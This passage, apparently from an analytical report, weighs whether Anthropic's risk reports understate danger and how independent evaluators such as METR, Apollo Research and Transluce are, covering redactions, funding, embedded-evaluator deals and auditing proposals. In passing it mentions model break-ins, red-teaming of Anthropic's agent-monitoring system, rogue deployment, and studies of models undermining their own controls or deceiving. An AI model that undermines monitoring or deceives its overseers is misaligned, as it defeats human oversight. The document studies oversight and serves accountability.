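| Full automation ruled out, large acceleration ignored | May 2026 | Inference | Lower | No |
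| Examples of weaker monitoring withheld | October 2026 | Wording | Lower | Yes |
| "Not yet by a factor of 2" for about 1.97 | November 2026 | Wording | Lower | Yes |

Eight of the nine made the models look safer. The exception is the reliance on staff opinion. METR distrusts such surveys partly because of a trial it ran in 2025, in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated the model, and the survey would have exaggerated the risk.

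If each of the other eight faults had been as likely to raise the apparent risk as to lower it, the chance of all eight lowering it would be

0.5⁸ = 1/256

This calculation is misleading as evidence of a lean toward understating risk. METR was checking arguments that the risk was low, so it looked for gaps that might mean the risk was higher. If Anthropic had exaggerated some danger, correcting the error would not have changed its conclusion, and METR would have had little reason to mention it. Reviewers of an argument for low risk will therefore report mostly faults that understate risk, even when the argument was written without bias. Three of the eight faults also come from the same survey, so they aren't independent.

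The factual errors and wording choices are better evidence, because a reviewer checking a text for accuracy would probably report a slip in either direction. But the table has only three such items, and if slips were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in a given direction one time in eight by chance.

Adding the faults that Anthropic found itself wouldn't help much in judging whether its staff are biased, because finding such faults would raise the apparent risk even at a company whose staff had no bias. An incomplete search for break-ins can only undercount them, and a company that assumes its weapons filters are running can only be wrong by underestimating the risk.

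The last column of the table is stronger evidence on premise 5 than the other columns are on premise 4. METR used unpublished material for the error of fact and for both choices of wording, but mostly didn't need it to spot weak inferences. Any careful reader could have noticed that research might speed up a great deal before AI replaces every researcher, but couldn't have known that a survey result of none out of 16 was missing an answer, or that the private report made a less definite claim than the public one. Outsiders can often judge a developer's reasoning from what it publishes, but they need the underlying evidence to check whether the published account matches it.

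### Evidence that Anthropic wasn't leaning

The most obvious evidence against a bias toward milder ratings is that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It also raised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding that its filters had been off for contractors. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that these were two of the four kinds of threat in the report, and that neither rating went above "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before.

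The higher ratings are evidence against a strong bias toward reassuring people, because a team with that bias would have kept the old ones. A mild bias is still quite possible. Anthropic had already disclosed three break-ins by its models when it published the higher misalignment rating, so "very low" would have been awkward to defend. The change also did the company little harm, since it went on to release another model with the rating at "low".

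Anthropic's dealings with METR are more persuasive. The company told METR about the missing answer and sent it the survey questions and the private text containing the sentence about exceeding a factor of two. It made no redactions in the May and October reviews, and Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's feedback on their review changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's public report in February also left out some evidence that would have helped its case. METR says the unpublished details it received, including examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6, were meaningful evidence of lower risk.

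People who were hiding something would have behaved differently on nearly all of these points, so the openness is strong evidence against deception. It is much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because people with an unconscious bias don't know they have anything to hide and would probably hand over the same files.

### Haste, disagreement and too few cases

Anthropic says haste contributed to at least one of these mistakes. It relied on an automated search for break-ins in July partly because it wanted to disclose them quickly. The miscounted survey may have a similar cause, since staff had to compress a complicated result into one sentence in the February report.

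People short of time have to choose what to check, and that choice can bias an assessment even if haste alone doesn't. Anthropic's staff questioned the five colleagues who had given worrying answers but not the 11 who had given reassuring ones. They may have had a good reason, because a single employee who really believed the model met the threshold would have been an important warning, but someone biased towards a reassuring conclusion would have made the same choice.

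Honest disagreement probably accounts for most of the weak inferences. Nobody has settled how sensitive an alignment test must be before a good result means much, so competent people can trust the same test to different degrees. Cotra makes a broader version of this point, saying that no company publishes safety claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. Where Anthropic and METR disagree about a test, the disagreement could come from METR's staff leaning towards worry.

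There are also only five reviews, all by one organisation and about one developer. With so few, a mild bias would be hard to tell apart from no bias. Nobody has done a study of risk reports like Turner's study of antidepressant trials.

In a fairer test, reviewers would record every mistake they find, including those that exaggerate the risk. If METR found 20 mistakes of fact or wording and 10 understated the risk, there would be less reason to suspect a bias. If 17 understated it, chance alone would be a poor explanation, because 20 tosses of a fair coin give 17 or more heads only about once in 800 tries.

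### One evaluator at four companies

In its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It focused on "rogue deployment", where agents run without the company's knowledge or control. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

METR wrote this assessment itself, whereas the five reviews commented on assessments written by developers. This removes some opportunities for a company's staff to influence the result, such as through the choice of questions and the wording of the conclusion. The companies still supplied much of the information. METR stated that none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. For METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR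 had found most informative.

The pilot shows that four competitors will take part in an assessment by the same outside team. It wasn't designed to compare each company's rating of its own risk with METR's, so it can't show which company is most inclined to understate the risk from its models. That comparison would require each developer to give METR a sealed rating before METR reached its own. If one company's ratings were consistently further below METR's than the others', readers would have a reason to discount that company's reports more heavily, or to ask what it knew that METR didn't.

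## How independent the outside evaluators are

Most of what the public knows about the unpublished parts of developers' risk reports comes from METR, so it matters how much METR depends on the companies it reviews. Giving an outside evaluator full access doesn't end a developer's expertise monopoly if the evaluator comes to depend on the developer.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. These are outside evaluators whose staff work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he supported the idea, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

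The main argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies is that outsiders usually test a finished model shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend less on the model than on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, which only someone inside can check. But evaluators who work inside a company also depend on its goodwill every day.

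### Five questions about any evaluator

A developer can influence an evaluator without asking for a particular answer. If it chooses the evaluator, it can avoid the ones known to be harsh, and if it pays, the evaluator has a reason to want the next contract. A developer that sets the scope can steer the work away from its weakest area, and one that controls publication can keep a bad result private. If the developer can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator has to consider that before reporting an unwelcome finding.

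Few assessors are independent on all five counts. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with that of a US company auditor and that of the PCAOB when it inspects the auditor.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Auditor of a listed company | PCAOB inspecting the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | A committee of the company's board | The law |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; developers supply access and free use of models | The company | Public companies and brokers, through compulsory fees |
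| Who sets the scope? | METR chooses its methods; Anthropic can limit the evidence | Mostly the auditing rules | The PCAOB |
| Who controls publication? | METR, apart from redactions | The auditor, whose opinion goes into the annual report | The PCAOB, though some criticisms stay confidential |
| Who can end it? | Either side | The company, which must disclose the change | Congress |

METR is more independent than the auditor in how it is paid, but less independent in scope and publication, mainly because outside rules protect the auditor. An American company can dismiss a difficult auditor, but it must publicly report the dismissal within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The auditor must then write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's description.

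### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic's terms have improved quickly. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release without pay. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and signed off on the final text (METR, 2026). Its evidence came mainly from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

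Anthropic announced a new arrangement with METR on October 15. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic and that the company can't veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says they use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. The review of Anthropic's misalignment claims published on October 20 fell under the old terms, which included a veto, because Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before the announcement.

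Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Its evaluators hold no equity in the company and are supposed to be financially and operationally independent of it. METR's team will find operational independence difficult while it works on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices. The arrangement makes sense for security, because evaluators are targets for theft too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

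Anthropic has chosen other evaluators besides METR. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

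Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Under a narrower agreement, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

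In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI picked its assessors well. But he argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the promise. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from that promise, but hopes that the pilots will lead to it instead.

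OpenAI chose all four assessors, and Apollo Research's access covers only agreed areas. Because the agreements are short, OpenAI can drop an assessor it finds too critical by not renewing, and nobody outside will know why. METR takes no cash from developers, and Apollo keeps staff with a financial interest in an organisation out of any evaluation of it.

The publication arrangements are the most encouraging part. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI withholds something important, Apollo can tell readers that this weakens its conclusions. Apollo and Transluce also announced what they would examine before they had any results. This is a little like registering a drug trial, because readers will notice if a promised report never appears.

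### What METR saw and could not publish

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the best example so far of what an outsider can do with unusually good access. A small team, working without payment to METR, spent 11 weeks on it, from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team also examined internal test scores for released and unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on computing power and hiring.

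METR got more access than it expected, as Brinsa notes, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. The team worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said that a pace 1.3 times or three times the old one would not have surprised it. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

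A reader can't properly check this estimate. METR's main analysis of the benchmark scores gave a factor of about 1.9. Equally reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR settled on about two partly because of other evidence it saw inside the company, and it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

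Anthropic says the redactions remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, saying competitors could benefit from the details.

The reason for withholding text is a good one in some cases. A detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research would help competitors, and someone worried about a race between developers should not want it published. But the same reason could be given for withholding a passage that was merely embarrassing, and a reader can't tell whether any of the withheld passages are of that kind.

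METR had some protection against this. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it could hardly describe some of them without revealing what was redacted. It also says that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

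Anthropic also let METR publish its conclusion that the company's August risk report understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating. This is evidence of real editorial freedom, though perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome the news that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. Letting METR publish a finding that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work would be stronger evidence.

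The study reduced Anthropic's monopoly on this question, because outsiders have now seen evidence that only employees had seen before. But nobody else outside the company can repeat METR's analysis, so no peers have checked its judgement. A second team under the same confidentiality terms could do so without publishing any secrets.

### The case against METR

The blogger SE Gyges thinks that METR can't check Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to Amodei's essay, which compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges published the post a month before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, but most of its objections still apply.

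Gyges first points to social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

The second objection is about money. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges estimates that METR's tokens are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces METR's funding back to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of, as well as a programme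 at RAND, a research institute, that more recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone knew this money would end up at METR but admits having no proof.

Gyges's other two objections are about size and power. METR told the press it had about 35 employees; Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision.

The experiments on auditors and advisers make the first objection hard to dismiss. Advisers in those experiments sided with clients they had only just met, so years of friendship could plausibly have a larger effect. Disclosing a tie doesn't remove its influence. Friends in the same research community may also share assumptions, so METR and Anthropic could miss the same problem even if neither is favouring the other. Shared assumptions could also make both too worried.

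The objection about money seems weaker. METR reports raising around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to buy some of the tokens it now gets free. Some of its donors may have interests in AI companies, but a donor with shares in Anthropic has much less control over a review than a client who pays for it. METR needs access more than tokens, because it could replace a lost grant, but only Anthropic can give it access to the company.

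METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it doesn't depend entirely on any one company. This protects it if a single developer takes offence, but would help less if several decided METR was too difficult to work with.

On staffing, Gyges is right that six people can't follow everything that thousands of employees do. They don't always have to. If a fault affects one record in a hundred, a random sample of 300 records has a

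1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of including at least one example, however many records there are. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published similar results from OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from another research group had also spent three weeks. A small team can therefore find specific faults. It would have much more trouble showing that a rare and well-hidden one doesn't exist.

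METR largely agrees with Gyges about its lack of power. In June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR (2026) therefore warned that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". By comparing the arrangement to bank supervision, Amodei claims more for it than METR had claimed for its own work.

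Being part of a government doesn't solve this problem by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted attempts to misuse it for hacking, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed the safeguards worked, and the public had to rely on that statement. Bank supervisors get their power from a legal right to inspect banks' books, and the institute had no comparable right.

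METR's record is the best reply to Gyges. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR's later reviews were also critical. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published these criticisms. Anthropic also corrected several faults after METR pointed them out, so METR has been some check on Anthropic, though it could not stop a release.

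METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews. That may well be because the ratings were right, but it also means nobody has yet seen how either side would behave if METR told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use, which is when METR's independence matters most. Anthropic might delay the model, argue with METR in public, or find reasons to work with someone else.

### Why more evaluators may not help

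The history of credit ratings is a reason for caution about one remedy, which is to have more evaluators so that no developer relies on one small nonprofit and no evaluator has a special relationship to protect. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business for decades, and many people hoped that more competition would improve it.

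Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older rating agencies gave higher ratings as a third, Fitch, gained market share. Their ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default, and less closely matched the interest rates investors demanded. Fitch didn't expand at random, so something else about the markets it entered may explain part of this. But the result makes sense if agencies compete for the approval of the companies they rate. An agency that expects to lose clients to a more generous rival also has less to gain from protecting its reputation.

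Competition does most harm when the client can see several opinions and publish only the best. Take the invented experts from the start of the argument, who call a risk "low" in 90% of cases when it is low and in 10% when it isn't. Now suppose that a developer secretly hires three of them, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one favourable verdict if it gets any. When the risk isn't low, the chance of at least one favourable verdict is

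1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

and when the risk is low, it is almost 100%. The published verdict is now only about 3.7 times as probable if the risk is low, compared with nine times for a single expert. A reader who started out undecided should be 79% confident that it is low, instead of 90%. The developer has hired more experts and given the public less information.

Three verdicts of "low" would be far stronger evidence than one if the developer had to name all three evaluators in advance and let each publish. Publication rules therefore matter more than the number of evaluators. OpenAI's pilots are reassuring in this respect because the identities of the four assessors are public.

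METR charges nothing, so it isn't in the position of a rating agency, but later entrants might be. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting AI products. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it sold other services to Enron while auditing its accounts. Accenture has the people that METR lacks, and an industry that needs hundreds of evaluators probably can't rely on donations. But Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

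### What the proposed remedies would fix

Several groups have proposed such standards. The most developed proposal comes from AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor.

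The levels mainly address scope. At present, a six-week review of one set of tests and an 11-week study with access to internal data both count as "independent evaluation", and a developer could advertise either. With agreed levels, a reader would know roughly how much an evaluator could see, and a customer or regulator could ask for a higher level. But a developer could still choose a friendly evaluator to carry out a demanding audit.

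Brundage and colleagues would deal with that partly through accreditation, which their proposed equivalent of the PCAOB could revoke. This narrows the developer's choice, and an auditor who goes easy on a developer to please it could lose the right to audit anyone. But with accreditation alone, the developer still chooses an auditor from the accredited list and pays it, as listed companies do, and can still end the contract.

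Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a different approach to scope. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to prove them true or false and report the results publicly. Each claim determines much of the evidence that the evaluators should see. For example, if a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, the evaluators need a list of those uses and the monitoring records for each. A developer that refuses to provide them has visibly failed to support its claim.

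A developer that writes the claims can still leave out the awkward ones. It might invite evaluators to check that monitoring is switched on, but make no claim about whether it works. Cotra's objection that companies' current claims are too vague to verify also applies here. The design would work much better if someone else decided which claims every developer had to make. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

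Publishing the evidence, as Cotra recommends, would address the question of who controls publication and let outsiders check the evaluators. It would also answer part of Gyges's complaint, because readers who could follow METR's reasoning would care less about METR's connections. The redactions in November show how far developers will limit such publication while they compete.

Secrecy can also protect the evaluator. If a developer knows the test questions, it can train its model to answer them well, on purpose or by accident. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Google DeepMind researchers have described an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's questions. That gives the evaluator full control over one part of the scope without requiring Google to reveal anything about its model.

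Of the five questions, payment and the power to end the arrangement are the hardest for developers and evaluators to settle between themselves. One option for payment is to follow the Gujarat experiment, which paid auditors from a central pool and assigned them by lot. Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, and a separate body could assign the evaluators. A lottery would have few teams to choose from, since only a few in the world are qualified, but the body could at least stop a developer from using the same friendly team every year.

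For the second, the rule on dismissed auditors would be easy to copy. A developer that removed an evaluator, or declined to renew its agreement, would have to announce it within days and describe any disagreements. The evaluator could publish a reply. Developers could write these terms into their agreements without waiting for a law or a scientific standard.
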